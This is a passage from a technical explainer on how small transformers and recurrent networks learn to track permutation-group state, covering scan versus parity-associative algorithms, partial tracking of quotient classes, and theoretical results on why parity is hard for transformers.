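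| Network | Highest score | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_3, parity-associative | 90.1% | 86.4% | 67.1% |
| S_3, scan | 3.3% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| S_5, parity-associative | 83.6% | 80.6% | 50.3% |
| S_5, scan | 5.9% | 3.8% | 3.2% |

The high-scoring heads were all in early layers. Some covered only part of the sequence. One responded to odd permutations near the middle, and another to those near the end.

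These heads probably contribute to the parity, but their attention patterns don't show how. The number of odd permutations can't always be recovered from an average over them, so the trained networks would need a reference like the blank token in the one-layer construction for parity, or another way to combine several heads.

In scan-type networks, attention in later layers became sparser and formed a tree, with each layer attending over a wider span than the one before. Li and colleagues drew only links with a weight above 0.95, but the tree still had redundant and crossing branches. They suspect that several trees overlap. A scan that produces every running product would have overlapping trees, because each position needs its own.

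### Where accuracy fails

Accuracy typically stayed near perfect up to roughly the training length and then fell steeply. In scan-type networks, accuracy on the state and on its parity (whether the arrangement is even or odd) dropped below 98% at the same length. In parity-associative networks, parity stayed accurate to a much greater length than the state.

Scan-type networks learned faster, reached a lower final loss and generally did better on longer inputs. Li and colleagues describe the second stage of the parity-associative algorithm as brittle and suggest that it may rely on heuristics or memorization. If so, it may not be accurate to call it an algorithm. The patching results show that information about the complement moves through the network as it would in a scan, but they don't show that the network combines this information by a rule that is correct for every input.

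The weakness also appears at shorter lengths in another experiment, in which Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 networks on sequences of 10 permutations, then 25, 50 and 100. They expected the short sequences to make parity less useful and so favour the scan. Two networks learned the scan and three learned the parity-associative algorithm, so the schedule had no clear effect. After training on 25 permutations, all five were perfect at that length, but only the two that learned the scan were also accurate at length 50.

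### What decides between the two

The groups already differ early in training. Scan-type networks improve on state and parity together, reaching longer sequences as training goes on. Parity-associative networks first learn the parity over all 100 positions and only then learn the state. When comparing training conditions, Li and colleagues therefore sorted the networks after 10,000 steps, about 7% of the full training, by comparing the lengths at which state and parity became inaccurate. The proportions they report depend on this early difference, not on patching and probing every finished network.

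For S_3, architecture and starting weights had the largest effect, and the number of parameters had little. The table shows the proportions under different kinds of earlier training.

| Training before S_3 | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| None | about half of each type | mostly parity-associative |
| Ordinary text | about half of each type | mostly scan |
| Random permutations | no change from no earlier training | no change from no earlier training |
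| Documents with topics | all scan | all scan |
| Parity of the product | parity-associative | parity-associative |
| Ordinary text, then parity | not reported | consistently parity-associative |

Unlike GPT-2, Pythia encodes positions by rotation, runs attention and the MLP in parallel instead of one after the other, and uses separate weights for the input and output embeddings. Because the models differ in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show which difference matters.

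The documents with topics are artificial texts of 100 tokens, each an element of S_3. Each document mixes four topics, and each topic favours certain permutations. In one topic, for example, about 85% of the tokens are 321. The network learns to predict the next token, which does not require composing permutations, but every network that began with this task went on to learn a scan. A second set of topics had the same effect. Starting with documents of uniformly random permutations did not change how often networks learned each algorithm, so exposure to the tokens alone cannot be the reason.

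It isn't clear why recognizing topics should favour a scan. Pretraining on ordinary text also moved Pythia toward the scan, perhaps because ordinary text has topics too. But pretrained GPT-2 networks remained evenly split between the two algorithms, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

A network that first learns to output only the parity of the product already has the first stage of the parity-associative algorithm when it starts on the full task. This earlier training switched even pretrained Pythia networks from the scan to the parity-associative algorithm. Adding a second loss that trained an early layer to represent parity had the same effect. When the loss also trained that layer to keep the original permutation, the networks usually did better on longer inputs. Part of the second stage's problem may therefore be that the network discards information about the updates too early.

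In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Belinda Li says that models build heuristics learned early in training into their mechanisms. The steering experiments support this for parity in S_3, but they don't show that every early heuristic is harmful or that the topic documents work by suppressing one.

### Later attempts to repeat the results

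Zhang and Li repeated the S_3 training on Pythia-160M with four runs, three from random weights and one from pretrained weights. By the same early test, the run from pretrained weights and two of the runs from random weights were scan-type, and the other run from random weights was parity-first. Li and colleagues, by contrast, had found that networks trained from random weights usually learned parity first. Four runs are too few to establish the proportions, but they confirm that both outcomes occur.

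Zhang and Li trained on new sequences throughout, while Li and colleagues reused theirs. This difference probably had little effect on the early test. Training for 10,000 steps with a batch size of 128 uses 1.28 million sequences, so the original networks had gone through their 900,000 training sequences less than one and a half times.

A larger set of runs gives more support to the original proportions. Zhang and Li trained Pythia-type networks on S_3 at four depths, using eight sets of random starting weights at each depth. After 10,000 steps, seven of the eight 12-layer networks tracked parity, but accuracy on the state first fell below 98% at a median position of 39. With three layers, the median was 6.5. The deeper networks therefore stayed accurate further into the sequence, though these runs alone do not show what the networks would have learned with more training.

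Size may also matter more among small models than the original comparison suggests. In an exploratory run with Pythia-70M trained from random weights, accuracy fell below 98% at position 9 for the state and at position 91 for parity. With pretrained weights, it fell below 98% for both at position 8, and parity accuracy after that was 52.9%, close to chance.

The results for S_5 are harder to reconcile. Zhang and Li trained networks of 4, 8 and 12 layers from 36 pairs of seeds, each pair fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. Every network either learned parity first or made no progress, and none appeared to learn the scan. The amount of training does not explain the difference, since each network saw about 19 million sequences, compared with 18 million (including repeats) for the original networks. But Zhang and Li's networks were a third as wide as Pythia-160M and had no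 pretraining on text. Learning the scan in S_5 may depend on the greater width, the pretraining or both.

Zhang and Li also ran the training code that Li and colleagues had released for S_5, and the network did no better than chance. They used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that Li and colleagues report using only for models above 700 million parameters, so low precision may explain the failure, rather than a fault in the original finding. There is good evidence that both types occur in S_3, but how often each occurs, and whether networks learn the scan in S_5, appear to depend on the training set-up.

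### From permutation symbols to language

Li and colleagues ran a small test in English. The network read a series of instructions such as "swap positions 2 and 3" and "rotate the last item to the front", and had to give the final order at the last full stop. For example, swapping positions 2 and 3 turns ABC into ACB, rotating the last item to the front gives BAC, and swapping positions 1 and 2 restores ABC. Both a pretrained Pythia-160M and one trained from random weights showed the exponential patching curve and rising state-probe accuracy of an associative method.

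The types were the reverse of those usually seen with permutation symbols. The pretrained network looked parity-associative, with parity readable in early layers, while the network trained from random weights looked more like a scan. This suggests that how the input presents the updates can affect which algorithm a network learns. The test is less exact than the main experiments because a swap takes five tokens and a rotation seven, so a patch up to a given token can cover different numbers of instructions in the two inputs. Also, although the sentences were in English, the task was still S_3, and the networks had trained on it.

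Li and colleagues say it remains open whether networks use the same mechanisms for other tasks. In an earlier version of their paper, they singled out situations described in natural language as the most important open case. The MIT article suggests that larger models such as GPT-4.1 would probably give similar results after fine-tuning, because size made little difference in the experiments. This extrapolates a long way from small networks, and it concerns what models do after training on permutations, not the methods they already use for text.

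Two papers give reasons to expect language models to track state differently from transformers trained on permutations. *Learning State-Tracking from Code* points out that experiments with a label for every state do not translate to next-token prediction, which is how language models are usually trained. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* finds that when entities in a text undergo several changes, language models retrieve and combine the relevant information at the last token instead of building up states across tokens or layers.

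## When a model tracks only part of the state

Parity-associative networks learn the parity of the running product before the rest of the state, and some networks never get past learning part of the state in this way. Zhang and Li found that small transformers often track the exact state for only a few steps. After that, they identify a class of possible states and assign equal probability to each member. Both the class and the resulting accuracy can be predicted from the structure of the group.

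### Classes of states in S_4

S_4 has 24 states, one for each arrangement of four objects. Parity divides them into two classes of 12, so a network that tracks only parity can narrow the state to 12 candidates.

A finer division uses the three ways of splitting four objects into pairs: AB|CD, AC|BD and AD|BC. The four places also split into pairs in three ways, and each arrangement matches every split of the objects to a split of the places. In 2134, for example, AB|CD goes with 12|34, AC|BD with 14|23 and AD|BC with 13|24. The arrangements 1243, 3421 and 4312 give the same matching. There are six matchings, so knowing the matching narrows the 24 arrangements to four.

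The classes in both divisions are cosets. For a subgroup H and a state q, the right coset Hq contains the products hq for every h in H. If H is the set of 12 even permutations, the cosets are the two parity classes. If H is V_4, which consists of 1234, 2143, 3412 and 4321, they are the six classes of four. The cosets of a subgroup form a quotient group when the subgroup is normal, meaning that Hq and qH contain the same elements for every q. Both subgroups meet this condition. The parity classes combine like integers under addition modulo 2, and the six smaller classes combine like the elements of S_3.

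The six permutations that leave object A where it started also form a subgroup, but it isn't normal. Its right cosets sort the states into four classes by A's current place. These classes don't form a quotient group, because where a stretch of updates takes an object from place 1 doesn't determine where it takes one from place 2.

The abelianization of a group is its finest quotient in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Products of commutators, elements of the form xyx⁻¹y⁻¹, form a normal subgroup whose cosets are the classes of the abelianization. For S_3, S_4 and S_5, these are the two parity classes. A_4 has three classes of four. In A_5 the commutators generate the whole group, so there is a single class of 60, and a model that ignores order has nothing to track. Below, f is the number of states in each class.

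### Even guesses within a class

Zhang and Li's main networks have four layers, a width of 256 and about 3.2 million parameters. They learned to predict every running product in sequences of 100 elements, each drawn at random from the whole group. The study covered every non-commutative group with up to 12 elements and several larger ones, with three training runs for most groups. Each run used 19 million sequences, or twice as many for some groups, including D_4, A_4 and SL(2,3) in the table.

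The table gives average accuracy over positions 17 to 100, as a range across runs. C_8 is addition modulo 8, D_4 consists of the eight symmetries of a square, and SL(2,3) consists of the 2×2 matrices modulo 3 with determinant 1.

| Group | Elements | Class size f | 1/f | Class correct | State correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_8 | 8 | 1 | 100% | same as state | 98.5–99.5% |
| D_4 | 8 | 2 | 50% | 99.9–100% | 49.9–50.0% |
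| S_3 | 6 | 3 | 33.3% | 99.9% | 33.3–33.4% |
| A_4 | 12 | 4 | 25% | 100% | 25.0% |
| SL(2,3) | 24 | 8 | 12.5% | 99.9–100% | 12.4–12.5% |
| S_4 | 24 | 12 | 8.3% | 99.8–100% | 8.3–8.4% |
| S_5 | 120 | 60 | 1.7% | 79.4–100% | 1.3–1.7% |
| A_5 | 60 | 60 | 1.7% | only one class | 1.7% |

A_4 and SL(2,3) have the same abelianization, with three classes that combine like integers added modulo 3. The networks therefore learned the same amount about the state in both cases, but they were right half as often on SL(2,3) because its classes are twice as large. Accuracy is the same on S_5 and A_5, but it is exactly chance on A_5 and twice chance on S_5, because the networks track parity in S_5.

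A network can reach an accuracy of 1/f by guessing evenly among the f members of the right class, or by confidently picking one member and being right one time in f. To tell these apart, Zhang and Li examined individual predictions. One A_4 network found the right class 99.96% of the time and the right state 24.98% of the time. Within the right class, its probabilities differed from an even split by an average of 0.0002 bits (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence). Linear probes on the last layer of A_4 networks identified the class almost perfectly but did no better than chance at identifying the true state within it, though a nonlinear probe might find more.

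A model can also track a finer class than the abelianization. In another set-up, with only odd permutations as inputs, a transformer tracked the S_3 quotient of S_4, which depends on the order of the inputs. It identified this class almost perfectly through position 20 and 72% of the time at position 100. When it got the class right, it chose the right one of the four states in that class 25% of the time. In five of the 21 runs on seven groups in this set-up, the model tracked a quotient between the abelianization and the full state.

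### What the inputs reveal without their order

Zhang and Li call a model order-blind if its output depends only on how often each element occurs in the input. They prove that, for sequences of three or more elements, such a model can compute a property of the product on every input if and only if that property is the same for all members of each abelianization class.

One direction is straightforward. The classes of the abelianization commute, so counting the elements determines the class of their product. For the other direction, consider the inputs x, y, z and x, z, y, each followed by any number of identity elements. An order-blind model must give them the same output. But their products are related by

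xyz = (xzy) · (y⁻¹z⁻¹yz),

where the last factor is a commutator. Because x is arbitrary, xzy can be any element of the group. The property must therefore stay the same when any element is multiplied by any commutator, and repeating this step reaches every member of the class. (With only two inputs there is no free factor x, and a little more information survives.)

An order-blind model could still do better than 1/f by guessing, because some members of a class may be more likely than others given the counts. If the input consists only of identity elements, for example, the product is certain. Let C_t be the highest accuracy that any order-blind model can reach on random sequences of length t. Zhang and Li prove that C_t never increases with t and that

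0 ≤ C_t − 1/f ≤ (1 − 1/f) · √((t + 3) / 2^(t+1)),

so the advantage disappears quickly. In S_4, the best possible accuracy is about 41% for three updates, 12% for eight and 8.4% for 17, compared with a limit of 8.3%.

This is because shuffling a long sequence spreads its product almost evenly over the class. Some short block of elements can be reordered to give any member of the commutator subgroup as its product. A long random sequence almost certainly contains many copies of this block, and shuffling each copy brings the product's distribution closer to even by a fixed factor.

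The theorem describes the best that an order-blind model can do, but it doesn't show that trained transformers are order-blind. Zhang and Li tested this by shuffling the inputs before each position. In 28 runs on seven groups, the shuffle changed the predictions beyond the exact stretch by 0.001 to 0.016 bits on average, where 1 bit means completely different predictions. The networks therefore used order very little there, although they clearly used it at the first few positions.

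Training probably stops at the abelianization because one attention layer is enough to count the elements, whereas finding the exact state requires composing them. Zhang and Li leave the cause open.

### Combining stretches and updating one step at a time

Zhang and Li also prove which partial summaries of a state a network can keep up to date. These depend on whether the network combines whole stretches of updates or adds one update at a time.

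Let s(g) be a summary of the product g. A scan has to combine the summaries of two neighbouring stretches without access to their contents, so s(g) and s(h) must determine s(gh). The summaries then form a group, and the elements with the same summary as the identity form a normal subgroup. Two products share a summary exactly when they lie in the same coset of this subgroup, so the group of summaries must be a quotient of the original group.

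To process updates one at a time, a model only needs the summary s(g) and the next element x to determine s(gx). The right coset Hg satisfies this for any subgroup H, normal or not, because (Hg)x = H(gx). For example, a player who follows only object A can update A's place after each swap, but can't work out A's final place by combining summaries of two separate stretches of swaps if each summary records only where A ended up.

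The difference is largest in A_5, whose only normal subgroups are the whole group and the identity, so a summary that combines arbitrary stretches has to contain either the exact state or no information about it. A step-by-step summary could record where one object is, which leaves 12 possible states, or where two are, which leaves three.

Recurrent networks pass through such stages. Zhang and Li trained two-layer LSTMs and GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler relative) with about as many parameters as the transformers. On A_5, all six runs at the learning rates that worked went through a stage of tracking the positions of only two objects, which sorts the 60 states into 20 classes of three. Accuracy stayed near 1/3 for a while, then every run reached almost exact tracking, though one later lost it. One LSTM on S_5 learned the position of one object, then two, then three, and finally the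 whole arrangement, as its accuracy rose from about 1/24 to 1/6 to 1/2 to 1. It had no separate parity stage.

These levels of accuracy could have other causes, so Zhang and Li also checked the wrong answers. If a network tracks only the positions of two objects, its wrong answers should still put those two objects in the right places. They compared the errors on S_5 with the predictions for all 156 of its subgroups, and only one subgroup's predictions matched the errors at each stage.

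Zhang and Li found no stages with non-normal cosets in standard transformers. In 41 trained transformers on nine groups, a search that did not specify any subgroup in advance found the abelianization classes in 38 and the full state in three. The algebra could explain this if these transformers combine stretches of the input, but a network that simply counts elements would give the same result. Zhang and Li describe the contrast as an observation, not a limit on what transformers can do. A transformer with recirculation, which feeds later representations back into earlier layers, did go through such a stage, but only from one set of starting weights.

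Not every recurrent network behaves like the LSTMs. None of 21 runs with Mamba-2, a state-space model, reached 90% exact accuracy on D_4, A_4 or S_4, and the better runs ended up tracking only the group's abelianization. The GRUs also failed on A_5 at a higher learning rate. In *Symmetry in Time* (2026), linear recurrent networks trained on A_5 and S_5 either learned the whole group or stayed near chance. Its S_5 networks, trained with only final answers as labels, learned parity in one channel and, at the same time, the rest of the state in a second channel above it.

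### Where the partial state is stored

In four of the six recurrent networks trained on A_5, the average hidden vectors for the 20 classes lay close to the corners of a regular dodecahedron. The 60 rotations of a dodecahedron compose in the same way as the elements of A_5, and each input moved the class averages approximately as one of these rotations would.

The networks also used this representation. Zhang and Li replaced a few components of one sequence's hidden vector (three in these four networks, seven in the other two) with those from another sequence, then ran the network on the rest of the first sequence. Over the next 50 positions, 90 to 99.9% of the predictions followed the class from the other sequence.

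In a similar test on transformers, replacing the whole vector at position 51 before the last layer usually changed the class predicted there, but 20 positions later the median network still followed the original class in 99.8% of cases. This is consistent with a transformer recounting the inputs at every position instead of carrying a class forward, but the test can't rule out a state spread over several positions.

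### Why other transformers track the full state

These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose networks tracked S_3 and S_5 through about 100 updates, and with those of Liu and colleagues, whose transformers tracked even A_5 almost perfectly. The experiments differed in depth, width, starting weights and inputs. The number of training sequences does not explain the first conflict, since it was about the same in both studies.

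More layers help, but they do not guarantee exact tracking. In the wider, Pythia-type networks that Zhang and Li trained on S_3, the median exact stretch was about six times as long with 12 layers as with three. A scan that uses one layer per round can cover only 16 updates with four layers. This may partly explain why the small networks stop early, though Zhang and Li did not test this. On S_5, however, one 12-layer network of width 256 reached 90% exact accuracy, while three others remained below 3%. Heo and colleagues report a similar pattern when networks predict how a sequence of A_5 rotations moves a point on a sphere. More layers reduced the error, but the results of deep transformers varied between runs.

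Pretraining on text may help, but S_3 does not require it, since two of Zhang and Li's Pythia-160M networks appeared to learn the scan from random starting weights. While the network that learned parity first was tracking only parity, it guessed almost perfectly evenly among the three states with the right parity. Not every failure to track state follows this pattern. Beyond the positions they tracked exactly, the scan-type networks often gave high probability to a wrong state, and only about half of their probability fell on states with the right parity.

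The choice of inputs also affects whether a model tracks the full state, most clearly for D_4. Zhang and Li trained three-layer networks, using a recipe adapted from Liu and colleagues, on sequences that contained only a quarter-turn and a reflection. All three runs tracked the full state with more than 99.9% accuracy. When the inputs could be any of the eight symmetries, two of three runs identified only the class.

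When the only possible inputs are a turn and a reflection, counting can give the exact state. The state depends only on whether three numbers are odd or even: the number of turns, the number of reflections, and the number of turns at even positions. "Turn, reflect" and "reflect, turn" contain the same moves, but the third number distinguishes them because only the second sequence has a turn at an even position. Probes and patching indicated that the successful networks used such counts.

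The method fails if the inputs also include a move that leaves the state unchanged, because this move shifts later turns between odd and even positions. Networks trained with it as a third input were accurate for only 23 to 26 positions, then guessed between the two states in a class. Having only three permutations as inputs may likewise have made A_5 easier for Liu and colleagues' networks. This can't explain Li and colleagues' results on S_3, where the inputs included all six permutations. Their networks' greater depth and width are more plausible reasons.

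Restricting the inputs can also make it possible to learn tasks that require more than counting at odd and even positions. In the integer Heisenberg group, one kind of move raises or lowers a counter, and another adds the counter's current value to a total or subtracts it. Four-layer transformers trained at a higher learning rate tracked the counters and the total with 98% accuracy over positions 17 to 100.

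### Solutions that training does not reach

Zhang and Li continued one S_4 run for five million updates, or 1.28 billion sequences. At the end, the four-layer network was accurate for only nine positions, and it had never exceeded ten. Over positions 17 to 100, it identified the parity 99.7% of the time but found the exact state in only 8.3% of the cases where the parity was right. Accuracy on the finer S_3 quotient never exceeded 34.1%, about what guessing among the three classes with the right parity would give.

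S_4 is solvable, so transformers of some fixed depth can track it at any length. Four layers may not be enough, however, and the constructions described earlier use more. The run therefore shows that a network can still have only a partial solution after very long training, but it does not show that this network could have represented a full one.

S_3 is a fairer test, because Liu and colleagues' construction tracks it with four layers, but Zhang and Li's four-layer networks settled at an accuracy of 1/3. Even this comparison isn't exact, since the construction relies on a blank token at the start and these networks have none. Without one, they must give the same output at every position of a sequence that repeats a single element, so they can't be right on every input. The missing token is unlikely to explain the failure on random sequences, because the same architecture reached 99% on C_8.

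The training data contained enough information to learn S_4, since LSTMs and GRUs with about as many parameters as the transformer reached 99% exact accuracy on it within 8,000 updates. The obstacle must therefore be the transformer, its training, or both.

Zhang and Li looked for such an obstacle in the gradients, the directions in which training changes the weights. They changed the first element of a sequence in every way that kept the class of the product the same, so that each member of the class was the right answer once. At position 40 in nine transformers, the parts of the gradient that favoured particular members almost cancelled, leaving a sum only 1 to 3% as large as if they had all pointed the same way. Each example therefore contained a signal about the exact state, but averaging removed almost all of it.

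This would explain why the networks stay at a partial solution, but the interventions do not confirm it. Altering the gradients to disturb the cancellation did not extend the exact stretch. Pushing the weights towards those from a later point in training didn't either, though it improved accuracy at some positions.

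## Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is a standard example of what transformers fail to learn, yet networks that never learn to track S_3 or S_4 in full often still track the parity of the permutations' product. Part of this apparent conflict arises because "parity" is the name of three different tasks, all about the parity of bit strings.

In full parity, the network reads n bits and gives a single answer, which is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 otherwise. In sparse parity, the answer depends on only k of the n positions, and the network has to learn which positions matter from examples. In running parity, the network gives the parity of the bits so far at every position, as the parity automaton does. For the string 1011, the full parity is 1, the running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the sparse parity over positions 1 and 3 is 0.

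The networks that tracked the parity of permutations were trained with a label at every position, so their task resembled running parity. Full parity is harder to learn, as Ebrahimi and colleagues found with a transformer at lengths up to 20. Most of the theory below is about full parity.

### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function at a string is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the function's value. The average sensitivity of the function, or simply its sensitivity, is the average over all 2^n strings of length n. The table shows this calculation on four bits for parity, majority (1 if there are more 1s than 0s) and the function that returns the first bit.

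| Number of 1s | Strings | Parity | Majority | First bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 4 | 1.5 | 1 |

Flipping one bit changes the majority only when the count is near a tie. In each of the 6 four-bit strings with two 1s, flipping either 0 creates a majority, and in each of the 4 strings with three 1s, flipping any 1 destroys it. The average sensitivity over all 16 strings is therefore (6 × 2 + 4 × 3) / 16 = 1.5.

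Parity's sensitivity equals the string length n, the highest possible value, while majority's grows only in proportion to √n and the first bit's stays at 1. For 100-bit strings, the three sensitivities are 100, about 8, and 1.

### Why confidence should fall with length

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, gave the best-known argument that parity is a problem for transformers. He notes that parity arises in evaluating nested negations, where the result depends only on whether the number of "not"s is even or odd.

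Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity. Suppose a positive output score from the network means "odd" and a negative score means "even". If the network classifies every string correctly, then any two strings that differ in one bit have scores with opposite signs.

The next premise is that a single token has little influence. If the weights and position encodings are bounded, attention scores stay within some range from −B to B, and no token in a string of length n can receive an attention weight above e^(2B)/n. Flipping one bit therefore changes the attention averages at other positions by an amount of order 1/n, and an MLP with bounded weights can magnify this change only by a constant factor. In the next layer, the flipped position may hold a very different vector, but its attention weight is again of order 1/n. The other positions have each changed by only about 1/n. After a fixed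 number of layers, the final score has changed by at most C/n, where C depends on the network but not on the length. (This assumes that the network gives its answer at a separate marker token, which never flips.)

Together, the two premises imply that every score is within C/n of zero. If C is 10, the network can give the right answer a probability of at most 52.5% on strings of length 100, and 50.25% at length 1,000. As Chiang and Cholak (2022) write in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, the cross-entropy approaches 1 bit per string as strings get longer, the same as for random guessing between the two answers.

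The 1/n bound limits the network's confidence, but the network might still be right every time by a tiny margin. The same reasoning also predicts vanishing confidence on the first-bit task, since changing the first bit changes the answer, yet transformers learn that task well. The bound therefore can't be the whole reason parity is hard.

Hahn proves a stronger result for hard attention, in which each head copies from the single position with the highest score. Fixing a well-chosen small fraction of the bits draws every head's attention to them, so the output depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with n. Flipping one of the ignored bits changes the parity but not the output, so the network is wrong on one of the two strings. This proof needs no bound on the weights. It does not apply to tasks such as checking whether a string is all 1s, because fixing a single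 0 determines the answer.

### A transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak answered the argument by building a transformer with ordinary soft attention that computes full parity at every length. It has two layers and two heads. A classification token is at position 0, so a string of n − 1 bits occupies n positions. Let k be the number of 1s in the string.

In the first layer, one head averages over all positions, which gives k/n and 1/n. Each position i also has an encoding of i/n. The MLP at position i can therefore compute

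[k − i − 1]₊ − 2[k − i]₊ + [k − i + 1]₊,

divided by n, where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This expression is 1 when i = k and 0 at every other position, so it marks the position whose number equals the count. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and the other favours even ones, and the difference between their outputs shows whether the marked position is odd. For the string 10110, the count is 3, so the network marks position 3 and answers "odd". Unlike a table of remainders, this method needs no extra width for longer strings.

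When n is even, the score at the classification token is 2 tanh(c)/n² for odd counts of 1s and −2 tanh(c)/n² for even counts, where c sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. With c = 1, the string 10110 gets a score of 0.042, which corresponds to a probability of 51.1%. At n = 1,000 the score is about 0.0000015. The network classified every test string up to length 1,000 correctly, but its confidence fell as predicted.

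Layer normalization can restore the model's confidence on long inputs. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that arranges the score s as the vector (s, −s, 0, …, 0). If ε is 0, normalization rescales this vector to a fixed size however small s was, so only the sign of s matters. The output layer can then multiply the result by a large enough constant to make the cross-entropy as small as desired at every length.

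This breaks the premise about influence. When s is close to zero, a tiny change in it can flip the normalized vector from one large value to its opposite, so a bounded network can magnify a change without limit. But real implementations use a positive ε. With the common setting ε = 0.00001, normalization can enlarge a difference at most about 316 times, and the constructed network's confidence still declines on longer strings.

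Chiang and Cholak found a simpler remedy for the first-bit task. Multiplying attention scores by log n lets a head stay focused on one position as the string length n grows. They could not train transformers to learn parity. Weights that compute parity exist, so the difficulty must be in finding them through training.

### Steep minima

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, studied what happens to a network that computes a sensitive function when its weights change slightly. Let f_θ be the function computed with weights θ. They define sharpness as

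R(ρ, n) = the average of (f_{θ+Δ}(x) − f_θ(x))²,

taken over all strings x of length n and all changes Δ of size ρ. Suppose the network's outputs are 1 and −1 and its width d is more than 12 times its number of layers L. Their main theorem then states that

lim_{ρ→0} lim inf_{n→∞} R(ρ, n) ≥ lim inf_{n→∞} S_n/n − L · e^(−Ω(d)),

where S_n is the sensitivity of f_θ at length n and the last term shrinks exponentially with the width.

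For parity, S_n/n is 1 at every length. A network that ignores its input and always outputs 0 also differs from parity by exactly 1 on average. So for long enough strings, a random change to the weights, however small, leaves the network with about as much error as one that has learned nothing. For majority, S_n/n shrinks like 1/√n, and for the first bit it is 1/n, so the theorem does not imply this for either function.

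The reason is layer normalization. A bounded network can be very sensitive only if some vector has almost no variance before normalization, because dividing by a number near zero is what magnifies small differences. A random change in the weights will almost certainly give that vector some variance, which removes the magnification and most of the sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin note that Chiang and Cholak had already seen loss rise sharply after small changes to one parameter of their hand-built network. The theorem shows that any network of this kind must have the same weakness.

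The theorem lets the strings grow longer while the size of the change stays fixed, and only then lets the change shrink, so it doesn't give a length at which a particular trained network must become fragile. It also applies to encoders with a single output, in which every position can attend to every other. The networks that track running parity use causal attention and have an output at every position, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

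Measurements on short strings agree with the theory. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity, majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, with a separate network for each length from 4 to 30 and ten random starts for each. To measure sharpness, they then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, while for the other functions it was orders of magnitude lower and rose little.

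Hahn and Rofin also followed training on parity at length 25. Averaged over 39 successful runs, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero, then declined to a level well above its starting point. Training can therefore find a steep minimum at this length, but these averages do not show how often it does, because Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that did not converge.

If a minimum is very steep, even a network close to the exact solution fails once the strings are long enough. This is one reason for poor length generalization on parity. Another is that a trained network may be tested on counts of 1s that were absent from its training data. The theorem describes the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes through it, so it makes the failure of gradient descent plausible but doesn't prove it.

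### A bias toward low sensitivity

If sensitive functions need finely balanced weights, a network with random weights should rarely compute one. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues had already observed this in experiments in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022). They divide sensitivity by n, so parity scores 1 and a function chosen at random scores about 1/2.

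Researchers drew weights for transformers and LSTMs uniformly between −10 and 10 and estimated the sensitivity of the resulting functions, mostly on strings of 20 bits. The transformers' sensitivities were heavily concentrated at very low values, much more so than the LSTMs'. With the smaller starting weights that people use in practice, both kinds of network had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

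Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs to memorize random labels for 1,000 random 40-bit strings. Both architectures computed more sensitive functions as training progressed, and both eventually fitted every label. The transformers' final functions were still much less sensitive than the LSTMs', even though the labels contained no pattern that favoured low sensitivity.

Hahn and Rofin connected this bias to the steepness of the loss around minima. They trained transformers on part of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, labelled by a random function, and used each network's predictions to label the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals. New transformers trained on all 1,024 strings reached flatter minima for the completed functions than for the originals.

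A preference for simple functions can be an advantage. On functions that depend on only a few positions, including sparse parities over four of 40 bits, Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers generalized almost perfectly even when some training labels were wrong. The LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and did poorly on new strings. Transformers therefore did better than LSTMs on sparse parity, although they do worse on full parity.

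### What one layer cannot do, and what four can

Chiang and Cholak's construction left open whether one layer would be enough, and whether parity requires normalization without ε or encodings that depend on the total length. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) shows that one layer is not enough and that parity requires neither the normalization nor the encodings.

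They prove their lower bound by showing that any function computed by a one-layer transformer of fixed size has a sensitivity of at most √n times a power of log n, far below parity's n. In a single layer, each token's contribution to the final position depends only on its own bit and position, so every entry of a head's output is a ratio of two linear functions of the bits. The MLP and output layer turn these ratios into an answer that depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree. A theorem of Daniel Kane bounds how often the sign of such a polynomial changes when one bit flips, which gives the bound on sensitivity.

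The proof allows weights of any size, unlimited precision and any position encoding. It does not contradict the one-layer counter of Liu and colleagues, because that counter's MLP gets wider as the maximum length grows. The bound is nearly tight, since one layer can compute majority, whose sensitivity is of order √n.

The new construction has four layers, works with or without causal attention, and uses neither layer normalization nor any information about the total length in its position encodings. Like Chiang and Cholak's, it finds the position whose number equals the count of 1s and checks whether that number is odd or even. It finds this position by giving it a far higher attention score than any other. The scoring works only if 1s make up a small share of the string, so the first layer splits the input into an even number M of interleaved strings, each with 0s in place of the other strings'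 bits. It adds a 1 to each string, which leaves the overall parity unchanged because M is even. The later layers compute all M parities in parallel and combine them.

This network stays confident on long strings because its position encodings grow with the position. Attention scores can then grow too, so the premise that they are bounded no longer holds. Kozachinskiy and colleagues emphasize that the encodings grow only polynomially, but one entry is the tenth power of the position, which is 10^30 at position 1,000. The usual encodings, based on sines or rotations, stay within fixed limits. The construction shows what softmax attention can represent, but it gives little reason to expect that training would find such a solution.

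### Strings that no single flip can change

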